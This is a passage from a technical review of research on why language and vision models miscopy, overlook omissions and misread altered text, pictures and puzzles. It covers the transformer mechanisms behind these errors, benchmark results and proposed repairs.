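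Ríos-García and colleagues ran several follow-up tests for simpler causes of the gap. Names and chemicals take different numbers of tokens, but gaps of more than 25 points remained in every model when they equalised the token counts. Telling the models which character separated the items made little difference to the two with the largest gaps. With more reasoning, o3's accuracy barely changed and its gap tended to grow.

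In the most useful of these tests for telling perception errors from evaluation errors, the models had to restate the list with each item wrapped in a pair of tags. This requires them to reproduce every item and find where it begins and ends. All the models except o3 did this substantially better than they counted, so many of their wrong counts probably came from mistakes in adding up items they could identify. This suggests evaluation errors, although the two tasks ran as separate requests.

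In another test, the input already had tags around each item. If the models had been miscounting because they couldn't tell the items apart, the tags should have narrowed the gap. It stayed at 41 points for o3 and about 24 for Claude, but fell from 14 to 2.5 for DeepSeek. The smaller gaps are noisy, so the DeepSeek result is hard to interpret.

Giving models a Python tool did not remove the problem. In a simulated system that checks incoming requests, models had to count a list with Python and then submit both the list and the count. Average accuracy rose, but the gap between categories also grew. This may be because a model must first copy the list into the code, and the program counts the copied list even if it contains errors.

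Which categories a model counts poorly also depends on its training. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of the model Tulu 2 that were further trained on 60,000 examples from different datasets. None of these datasets was about counting, yet each changed accuracy on some categories in ways that were hard to predict. A tester who finds that a model counts cities reliably shouldn't assume the same for chemicals, or for the next version of the model.

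### Noticing what is missing

In a copying test, the model restates a text and a program finds the omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model can find the omissions itself. The model receives an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and must identify the missing lines. The benchmark contains 4,302 pairs, made from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software). The average pair is about 5,000 tokens long.

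The score is F1, so a model can't do well by listing the whole original. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
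| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

The scores are now history, since much stronger models have replaced all of these. The comparisons within the study are of more lasting interest.

When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, three models found the insertions with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in pull requests. Their scores on deletions averaged 56.9% lower. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, and a line about Hogwarts is easy to notice in a poem even without the original for comparison.

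Fu and colleagues suspected that attention has nothing to match where text has been deleted, so they tested putting a visible "missing line" marker at each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. That fits their explanation, but the marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader.

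Fewer deletions made the task harder. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can reproduce a long missing stretch in one go but has to find its place again for each isolated gap. This matters for checking documents because the dangerous omission is often a single line. Reasoning raised scores by 7.9% on average but used about 8,000 extra tokens, more than the two documents combined. The models may have been writing out the original again to find the gaps.

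Fu and colleagues warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model handles omissions well, because the benchmark supplies both the original text and a copy with whole lines deleted. A reviewer usually has to notice a missing fact in a text that is worded differently from its source.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested that harder case with notes from medical consultations. Starting from notes that matched the transcript, they made 298 flawed versions by deleting the main statement of a fact and 202 by adding or altering one. Models then scored each flawed note and its clean version against the transcript. Across eight ways of prompting them, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50–63% of pairs with a deletion, where guessing would give 50%.

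Doctors don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

Rewording the prompt did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. It worked better to have the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with questions about specific facts. In a single call, the procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with a deletion and 6.2% of those without. A version with separate calls for each stage flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and neither worked when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

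False alarms can make a model look better at finding omissions than it is. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them 10–15% of the time, although they proposed about 1.1 additions per list even when the list was complete. A stronger model found more of the missing answers but also proposed more additions. Its detection rate was indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate on one set of lists and lower than its false-alarm rate on another. An omission test therefore needs some complete documents, and its results should include how often the model reports a gap in them.

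In a staged extraction test, a program should compare the restatement with the source, because a second model used as the checker may overlook the same missing line.

### What a failed copy shows about reading

A correct copy of 3,000 random letters shows that the whole string was available to the model as it wrote, because no model could guess it. A failed copy is weaker evidence that the string was unavailable, because the error may be only in the output.

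The kind of failure narrows down the possible causes. If a model copies random strings perfectly but fails on repetitive strings of the same length, length alone is not the problem. Haque and colleagues suggest checking where the missing values fall, because a gap at the end points to truncation, while gaps throughout suggest that the model drifted from the input.

The cause of a copying error matters when the copy is used to test reading, because a model can read text correctly and still fail to write it out. For someone who needs the copy itself, the error is equally harmful either way. Code that lacks 20 of its 300 constants may run without an error message, whether the model misread them or only failed to write them.

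The best run of gpt-oss-120b contained 271 of the 500 numbers, which leaves open whether the model could read the other 229. A tester could check this by keeping all 500 numbers in the prompt and asking for only the last 100. If the model copied those correctly, it could read them in the full list, and the longer copy would have failed because it required so much output. If the model still failed, the tester could give it the same 100 numbers on their own. Copying them correctly then would suggest that the model has trouble finding or reading those numbers among the other 400.

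## Why transformers miscopy text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers that each use attention. A transformer copies text one token at a time, without a built-in copy command, and has to find the right place in the source for each token. It can do this by position or by matching recent text, and both methods can fail.

### Copying by position and by context

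Suppose a model is copying the string "K T R M" and has written "K T" so far. To copy by position, it works out that it needs the third token, finds that token in the source and writes "R". To copy by context, it takes the last few tokens it has written, here "K T", finds where they occur in the source and writes the token that follows them, which is also "R".

Suppose the string is "a b a b a c" and the model has written "a b a". Copying by position gives the fourth token, "b", which is correct. Copying by context is ambiguous because the last two tokens, "b a", occur twice in the source, followed once by "b" and once by "c". Matching the last three tokens doesn't help, because "a b a" also occurs twice. In a long run of one repeated letter, the recent text doesn't show when to stop.

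Copying by position would avoid this problem, but it is hard for a transformer to learn. Most transformers get word order from a **position encoding**, which makes attention depend partly on where tokens are. According to Wen and colleagues, most leading models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

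RoPE makes it easy for a model to attend to a token a fixed distance back, such as the previous token. But when copying, the distance depends on the length of the source. If the source has *n* tokens and three marker tokens separate it from the copy, the model has to attend *n* + 2 tokens back at every step, which is 6 tokens for "K T R M" and 42 for a source of 40 tokens.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix the two methods. This would explain why accuracy falls both with length, which makes copying by position harder, and with repetition, which makes context ambiguous.

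### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, known as heads. Some of them, which researchers call **induction heads**, match context. If a text contains "K T" and later another "K", an induction head makes "T" more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the mechanism as a pair of heads in different layers:

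1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and stores its identity. The position of "T" now also carries the information "preceded by K".
2. In a later layer, after the second "K", the induction head searches for positions that carry "preceded by K". It finds the "T" and raises its probability.

One layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "T" and the second "K" initially have no information in common, so attention has nothing to match.

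**Retrieval heads** similarly copy tokens from long documents. Wu, Wang and colleagues identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking a question about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing. Only about 3–6% of heads copied more than 10% of the sentence on average.

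When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on this test fell below 50%. Disabling 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. One of the hidden sentences was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A model's answer included the sandwich but not the park when some retrieval heads were disabled, and named the Golden Gate Bridge when all of them were.

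Models with all their heads intact also made mistakes, and their attention patterns differed between two kinds. When a model returned an irrelevant passage from the input, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, which carries little information, so the model probably did not take in the relevant content at all.

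The set of heads that copy text changes from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 13 retrieval heads per token, but 238 of its 1,024 heads served as one at some point. Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads with the highest average scores. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the scoring method used to identify retrieval heads counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find relevant text for a paraphrase.

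### Disabling induction heads

Experiments that disable induction heads test whether models need them for copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models ten lists of 14 different letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. They measured how likely the model was to follow a recalled letter with the next one in the list.

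For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that probability was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 when the researchers disabled the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, but only to 0.90 when they disabled 50 random heads. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it fell from 0.97 to zero when they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads and rose to 1.00 when they disabled 50 random ones.

The contrast is less clear in other conditions. With 100 heads disabled, Llama's probability was 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random heads, so disabling that many heads did severe damage whichever ones they were. In the version of Llama without instruction training, disabling 25 random heads did slightly more damage than disabling 25 induction heads. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test. The experiment shows that copying relies on induction heads, but it does not show how they behave when letters repeat, because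 no list contained the same letter twice.

Disabling a head removes everything it does, so the damage might come from losing a function other than induction. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) therefore blocked only the induction pattern of attention in 1% of the heads. This reduced Llama 3 8B's performance on pattern-recognition tasks about as much as removing those heads completely.

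### What attention looks like in a failed copy

Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of two symbols, up to 100 symbols long, to see both methods at work. Models trained on evenly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on lopsided ones, in which one symbol dominates. This suggests that they had learned to match context, which works well when long stretches rarely recur. Models trained on lopsided strings copied every type of string almost perfectly up to the training length, but not beyond it.

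The researchers then plotted the attention of a two-layer model during failed copies. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the source, which can serve as reference points for position, and some went to tokens at a fixed distance, a pattern typical of induction heads. In the second layer, attention should have gone only to the token the model had to copy next. In a failed copy of 100 symbols, it also went to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals.

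In a failed copy of a string longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became patchy and eventually broke down. Both maps fit the conjecture that the model mixes the two methods. But they come from a few examples in a tiny model, and an attention pattern doesn't prove what caused an error. Outside researchers can't draw these maps for closed models such as GPT-5.5, so the evidence for the explanation there is that their accuracy falls in a similar way.

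### What the theorems prove

Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant position encoding can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. With a shift-invariant encoding, such as RoPE, attention depends on the distance between tokens, so moving the whole text along by ten places changes nothing. To copy each symbol, the model must attend back by a distance that depends on the length of the source, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer to compute that length.

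With suitable weights, a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string up to a maximum length, which grows with the overall size of the weights. The first layer can use the markers to compute positions, and the second can use those positions to find the right token. Commercial models have many more than two layers, so the one-layer result does not explain their failures. Training apparently leads them to other solutions, and Wen and colleagues say that there is still no full theoretical account of why.

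Guo and colleagues prove a different limit, which comes from rounding. Attention adds up contributions from many positions, and a computer stores the running total with limited precision. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000, and adding more ones changes nothing. In a long run of identical tokens, each new token eventually adds the same amount, and the total then stops changing at some point. Once this happens in every layer, adding another token to the run no longer affects the model's prediction of the next token.

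Suppose a model has to copy 300 b's, each a separate token, and its predictions stop changing once it has written 200. It should write another "b" after the 299th and stop after the 300th, but it makes the same prediction in both cases. It therefore either makes a mistake before the 300th "b" or keeps writing b's until it reaches its length limit.

The proof applies under these conditions:

- Position affects attention only through an amount added to or subtracted from the match score, and this amount is constant beyond some distance.
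- The model adds contributions from left to right and rounds after each addition.
- The model always picks the most probable next token.
- The run length at which predictions stop changing is small compared with the longest text the model is meant to handle.

Making the layers wider does not remove the limit, but higher precision can postpone it. With *p*-bit numbers, the proof allows up to 2*ᵖ* additions per layer before the total must stop changing. For 16-bit numbers that is 65,536 additions, so the theorem guarantees failure only on very long runs, although totals may stop changing much sooner.

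The theorem covers models without position encoding and models that use some versions of ALiBi, which subtracts more from the match score the farther away a token is. It doesn't cover RoPE, so it doesn't apply to most leading models. It also doesn't cover sinusoidal encodings, which add a wave-like pattern to each token, or versions of ALiBi that compute each penalty directly instead of by repeated rounded addition.

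Models outside the theorem's scope can fail in the same way. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models with five standard choices of encoding on strings of up to 2,000 letters. They also trained a two-layer model with value rotations, a repair described below. These are the shares of exact copies near 2,000 letters, averaged over three training runs:

| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
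|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi, computed directly | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi (some heads see only the latest tokens) | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Value rotations | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The RoPE result for a single repeated letter varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

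Guo and colleagues also explain why RoPE has trouble with repetition. RoPE changes how much attention each token receives, but not the information the token passes on. If the source is all b's, shifting attention from one "b" to another returns the same information, so position can affect the result only through how much attention the markers around the string receive.

### Proposed repairs

Wen and colleagues propose giving each token two position numbers, a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, matching tokens are in the same column or a fixed number of columns apart, however long the text is. In tests on two-symbol strings, one-layer models with this encoding copied perfectly at up to about 1,000 times the training length.

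The researchers also built the encoding into a version of their 1.4-billion-parameter model. After the same training, it copied 92.0% of lopsided strings correctly at four times the training length and 61.8% at eight times, compared with none for the RoPE version. It scored 46.8% on common-sense questions, about the same as the RoPE version's 45.9%. The results for strings built by repeated doubling are unclear because, at eight times the training length, the paper's main results give 87.3% for this model, but its appendix gives 1.8% for the same size and training settings.

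The method depends on line breaks, and without them it works much like ordinary RoPE. A variant that learns where rows begin also copied well with a different separator. Both tests used single-line strings. In a forty-line expense report, the line to copy would be about forty rows back, so the distance to it would again depend on the document's length.

In Guo and colleagues' repair, position changes the information that attention returns. The first layer can attend to the marker at the start of the source or the copy, and rotate the returned numbers by an angle that depends on the distance from it. Four heads use rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. At token 100, for instance, dividing the position by these periods leaves remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9. The same combination does not recur until token 5,105, because the four periods multiply to 5,005. The second layer can then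 find the source token whose remainders are one step ahead of the current token's.

Guo and colleagues prove that a two-layer model of this kind can copy every string up to any chosen maximum length and stop correctly. Their trained models made no errors at tested lengths up to 2,000 letters, the longest in training, and averaged at least 98% accuracy between 2,008 and 5,000. On random strings, accuracy then fell to 0.35% at 5,008 letters. This drop comes just after the remainders begin to repeat, which is strong evidence that the models used them to keep their place. These models learned only to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how value rotations would affect a general language model.

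Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trace part of the problem to the last step of an ordinary model, which converts its internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They found that training corrections lost more than 99% of their strength when passing back through this step. They added a copy head, which scores earlier positions in the text instead, and mixed its predictions with the ordinary ones.

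In one test, small models had to continue sequences that repeated a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while models with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. In another test, which used random sequences that occurred twice, models with a copy head predicted the repeat better. They also had fewer induction heads, with 4 for sequences of 128 tokens in total, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models.

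The copy head makes it easier to write a token that is already in the text, but these tests don't show that it helps a model track its position in the text. In a sequence of one repeated symbol, pointing to any earlier position gives the right answer, and the model never has to predict when to stop.

### Losing the place

Many copying errors occur because the model loses its place in the source, not because it fails to process the content. When a phrase appears more than once, the model may match the wrong occurrence and copy real text from the wrong point, even with the whole source available.

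The result can look like a failure to read. Suppose the expense report has no line numbers, and "Taxi, $14" appears on both line 5 and line 30. After copying line 5, the model matches line 30 instead and continues with line 31. The copy leaves out the wine on line 23, although the model might have answered correctly if asked about it. This is an output error if the model has the content and loses its place only while writing. But a model also has to find the right place when it looks up a fact for a verdict. If it takes the amount from the wrong taxi ride, it has made a perception error.

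The position of the gap helps tell these cases apart. If the copy breaks off after one occurrence of a phrase and resumes after another, the model has probably lost its place. If the missing text has no repeated phrase near it, another cause is more likely.

A tester can also run the same reports with and without line numbers. "5. Taxi, $14" and "30. Taxi, $14" are different contexts, so a model that copies by context can tell them apart if its match includes the number. If the omissions disappear when the lines are numbered, the model could read the missing lines in the unnumbered reports too.

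## Reading what is expected instead of what is there

A model can also find the right line but copy it incorrectly. Suppose a receipt in the expense report comes from the "Hliton Hotel". The misspelling may be a sign of forgery, but the model copies it as "Hilton Hotel" and approves the expense. This is a **prior-driven error**, a misreading in which the model reports what is usual or plausible instead of what is there.

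A model can produce the same wrong copy in three ways. It may not have registered the swapped letters. It may have registered them, meaning that they changed its internal state, but still written the familiar word. Or it may have taken "Hliton" for a typing mistake and corrected it on purpose.

Missing the swap is a perception error, and correcting it on purpose is an evaluation error. An override is harder to classify. It is an output error if the model loses the input's spelling only while writing. If the familiar word has already replaced that spelling in everything the model uses afterward, the effect is the same as a perception error.

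### Misspelled documents

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) turned 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean into images of printed pages and had 15 systems extract the text. They also made altered versions of each page, each with about 5% of the characters changed. They shuffled the inner letters of some words in one version ("sdanartd" for "standard"), swapped in similar-looking letters in another ("stsndord"), and replaced words with random letters in a third ("xkpmewqi"). They scored English transcripts by word error rate, the edit distance in words divided by the number of words on the page.

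On the English pages, the alterations raised the error rate of two traditional text-recognition programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. Most general-purpose models had larger increases. Shuffled letters added 1.94 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.90 for InternVL3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with an increase of at most 0.23 points.

Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors on shuffled words. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the original word instead of the shuffled one in 24% of its errors, and olmOCR, a model specialised in documents, did so in 59%. Gemini 3 Flash and the traditional programs never did. GPT-5.4-mini got only 3.4% of the shuffled words wrong, so it restored the original for fewer than one in a hundred.

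Most of the added errors were in unaltered words. For GPT-5.4-mini, the error rate on those words rose from 0.73% on clean pages to 2.45% on pages with shuffled words. On a 600-word page, that is about 14 errors in unaltered words and one or two in shuffled ones. The rise in word error rate therefore mainly reflects how misspellings disrupt the reading of a whole page, and is weak evidence of how often a model restores a familiar word.

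Lee and colleagues warned two models that the page might contain typos and scrambled words, and told them to copy everything as it appeared. This helped only partly. The error added by shuffled letters fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B. But the instruction also caused more errors on clean pages, so Qwen3-VL-4B's total error rate on shuffled pages fell less, from 2.33% to 1.73%.

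### Handwriting

*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models transcribe 500 handwritten documents, including letters, medical notes, tables and formulas. Natural handwriting has no unaltered version for comparison, so the study used another language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to identify prior-driven errors. Wherever a transcript differed from the correct text, Qwen3-8B-Base scored how predictable each version was. An error counted as prior-driven if the wrong version was more predictable, or if it was invented text with no counterpart in the original.

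By this measure, 63–91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% for people who transcribed the same documents. In one medical note, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced two acute inflammations with diverticulitis and polyps of the colon, a plausible diagnosis that the doctor had not written. The human transcriber marked the illegible words with question marks.

Zhang and colleagues warn that this share describes the type of error, not how often errors occur. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 72%, although 78% of its errors were prior-driven. GLM-OCR had the lowest share of prior-driven errors, 63%, but scored only 54% overall.

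The contrast with people also depends on the kind of document. On formulas, the prior-driven share was 88–98% for models and 46% for people, but the transcripts give formulas in LaTeX, a markup code, and even harmless formatting differences can count as prior-driven. On free text, the share was 67% for people, higher than for eight of the 18 models. The measure also can't show what caused an error, since confusing two similar letters may by chance produce a more common word.

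### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Altered pictures allow a stricter test, because the tester knows both the correct answer and the expected one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models pictures such as a dog with five legs, a shoe with four Adidas-style stripes and a chessboard with a piece missing. The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On ordinary pictures of these subjects, all five answered every question correctly. These are their average results in the main test:

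| Subject | Correct answer | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (legs) | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards (rows and columns) | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags (stars and stripes) | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The figure for illusions looks better only because half of those pictures were unaltered. On the altered ones, accuracy was 24%.

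An expectation can also come from the material itself. Vo and colleagues made grids of dots or tally marks that followed an invented pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern. A model might similarly read a $41 taxi fare as $14 if it appeared among thirty fares of $14.

People also make this mistake when they have almost no time to look. After seeing an altered animal for 0.2 seconds, they counted the legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After two seconds, they were right 94% of the time.

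Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the familiar answer. Prompts helped much less. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and telling them to double-check raised it by 2.7.

Newer models still make these errors. In the same test, GPT-5 reached 31% and Grok 4 reached 18%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones.

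As in the tests with deleted lines, missing parts were harder to notice than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added.

Alzahrani and colleagues kept reasoning off in the main test. When they turned it on for four open-weight models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. They did not try this with Sonnet 5 or Luna, which may do better when they can reason first.

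### Whether the change registers

Vo and colleagues argue that models encode the alterations but still answer with what is expected. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open-weight model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals. The probe was 95% accurate on the image encoder's output and 89% accurate at the language model's last layer. The model itself was only 50% accurate, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

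They also mapped attention in another open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For an Audi logo with five rings, the model attended to all five but answered "four".

The probe shows that the information was present in one small model, but not that the model could use it. An image generator had added the fifth leg to a finished picture, so the probe may have partly detected traces of editing. The model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, although a probe at its last layer was right every time. There is no usual number of rectangles for the model to expect, so part of its trouble with legs is probably ordinary difficulty with counting.

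Other attention measurements suggest that models partly overlook the altered region. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts it had to count was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Artificially increasing that attention in 14 models raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model.

Lee and colleagues tested misspelled text by highlighting one word per page and asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. Shuffling the word's letters increased the attention the word received in some early and late layers and changed the model's internal state in the later layers. They conclude that the model detects the change but its output doesn't reflect it.

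However, those figures are averages over all the words, and the model restored only 4.9% of the shuffled ones. Of the 20 words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of words for which its internal state had changed least. The model may barely have detected the shuffling in these cases.

Wording can also affect what a model reports from a picture. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a picture's caption says that a girl smells a mushroom a woman is holding "up to her ___". A Qwen2.5 model filled the blank with "nose", but it answered "face" for the same picture when the caption read "in front of her ___". The first answer seems to follow the predictable wording rather than the picture, and the second may too, since "face" is also a likely word after "in front of her".

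### Misreadings that recur

In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) found that misreadings tend to recur rather than occur at random. They used Qwen3-VL-4B as a screen reader to turn screenshots of simulated phone apps into lists of text and buttons for a second model to act on. Because misreadings tend to recur, a tester who has the model read a page several times and looks for disagreements may miss them.

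When the reader misread an element in one session, it misread the same element in another session 73.2% of the time. Independent errors at the same overall rate would have recurred 30.9% of the time. When the reader got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time.

Some repetition was inevitable because the reader always chose the most probable token and the platform drew repeated screens identically. But with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, misreadings still recurred 61.1% of the time, compared with the 29.8% expected if errors were independent. Most of these misreadings were omissions, so not all of them came from the reader's prior expectations.

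Repeated sampling fails to expose such errors because it changes only which token is picked, not the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Hilton" a probability of 98% whenever it reads the receipt that misspells the name as "Hliton". There is then an 82% chance that ten readings will all produce "Hilton", and a majority vote will almost never produce "Hliton".

Vo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini five times on each question. On average, 93% of the answers to a question were the same. At least one of the five answers was correct for only 27% of questions, while a single run was correct for 18%.

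Agreement among readings therefore shows that a reading is stable, but not that it is correct. A tester who has the original can check the reading against it. A tester who doesn't is more likely to expose the error by changing the input, for example by enlarging the receipt or cropping it to just the name, than by having the model reread the same image.

Training can target recurring errors. Xu and Wang trained the reader on about 2,000 screenshots with correct lists, and the second model then completed 80.9% of its tasks. When they instead trained the second model on the same number of screenshots, it completed 55.6%.

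### Altered puzzles

Models make similar errors on familiar puzzles in typed text, where a blurred image can't be the cause. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compares 11 models on well-known puzzles and on versions altered to make the answer trivial. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions. Prompting the models to think in a structured way helped, but they still did worse on the altered versions.

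*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) alters the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors, so that switching is the wrong choice. Several models still recommended switching. Disguising classic problems without changing their structure also lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average. Models apparently recall a solution when the wording is familiar, which helps only if the puzzle is unchanged.

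Failure rates on altered puzzles can be misleading because of how researchers select the puzzles. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), puzzle writers were told to check that large models still gave the original answer after an edit, and to try another edit if they did not. Puzzles collected this way show that the error exists, but their failure rate exaggerates how common it is.

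A reasoning trace can help identify the cause. Jang and colleagues altered the classic problem of a growing rabbit population by making the first pair "permanently infertile". A reasoning model registered the words but dismissed their literal meaning as trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. If a trace goes straight to the usual solution, it doesn't show whether the model registered the altered condition.

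### Prompts that can separate the explanations

For the misspelled hotel, a tester could use the following prompts in separate conversations. The table shows the result that each explanation predicts:

| Prompt | Not registered | Registered but overridden | Corrected on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copy the receipt exactly, including any spelling mistakes." | "Hilton" | "Hilton", perhaps less often | "Hliton" |
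| "Copy the receipt, then list every word you corrected." | "Hilton", no correction listed | "Hilton", no correction listed | "Hilton", correction listed |
| "Is the hotel's name spelled 'Hilton' or 'Hliton'?" | "Hilton", or a guess | Often "Hliton" | "Hliton" |

The first prompt should come in two versions, one that only warns about typos and one that only bans correcting them. Lee and colleagues combined the two, so their result doesn't show which part helped. If the ban works without the warning, the model had probably been correcting on purpose. If the warning alone works just as well, the warning may only have made odd spellings seem more likely.

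The list of corrections depends on the model's account of what it did, and that account can be as wrong as the explanations in Cetoli's experiment with swapped words.

Asking the model to choose between spellings suggests the odd one to it, so the tester should also use receipts that really say "Hilton" and vary the order of the options.

Models can also miss a change when they are shown the original for comparison. Vo and colleagues showed models an ordinary animal beside its altered version and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), however, adding the original picture raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 7.8 points.

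For puzzles, the tester can ask the model to list the conditions, and any differences from the well-known version, before solving the puzzle. If the list includes "permanently infertile" but the solution ignores it, the model registered the condition at least while writing the list.

Discouraging the expected answer can also help show whether a model perceived what was there. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers from o4-mini fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Most of its new answers were also wrong, so it probably had not registered how many legs there were. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but three quarters of the test animals had five legs, like one of the examples, so it may have guessed some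 of the answers.

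## Reading and answering tested on the same items

Some studies test reading and answering on the same items in separate conversations. Others check what the model reads or writes down while it works on the answer.

### Reciting a problem but answering it wrongly

In October 2025, Du and colleagues tested recitation and answering on the same problems with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They split each problem into evidence and a question. There were four kinds of task:

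- **Exam questions** from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evidence was the problem, and the question contained the four options.
- **School mathematics** from the benchmark GSM8K. The evidence was the problem with worked steps.
- **Coding** from the benchmark HumanEval. The evidence described the function to write.
- **Sums**. The evidence gave the values of 50 variables, and the question asked for the sum of three of them.

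Du and colleagues put the evidence in one block at the start to make it as easy as possible to find. Unrelated essays by Paul Graham followed as filler, and the question came last. The models recited and answered in separate calls.

With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, the same share as without filler. Its accuracy in answering still fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

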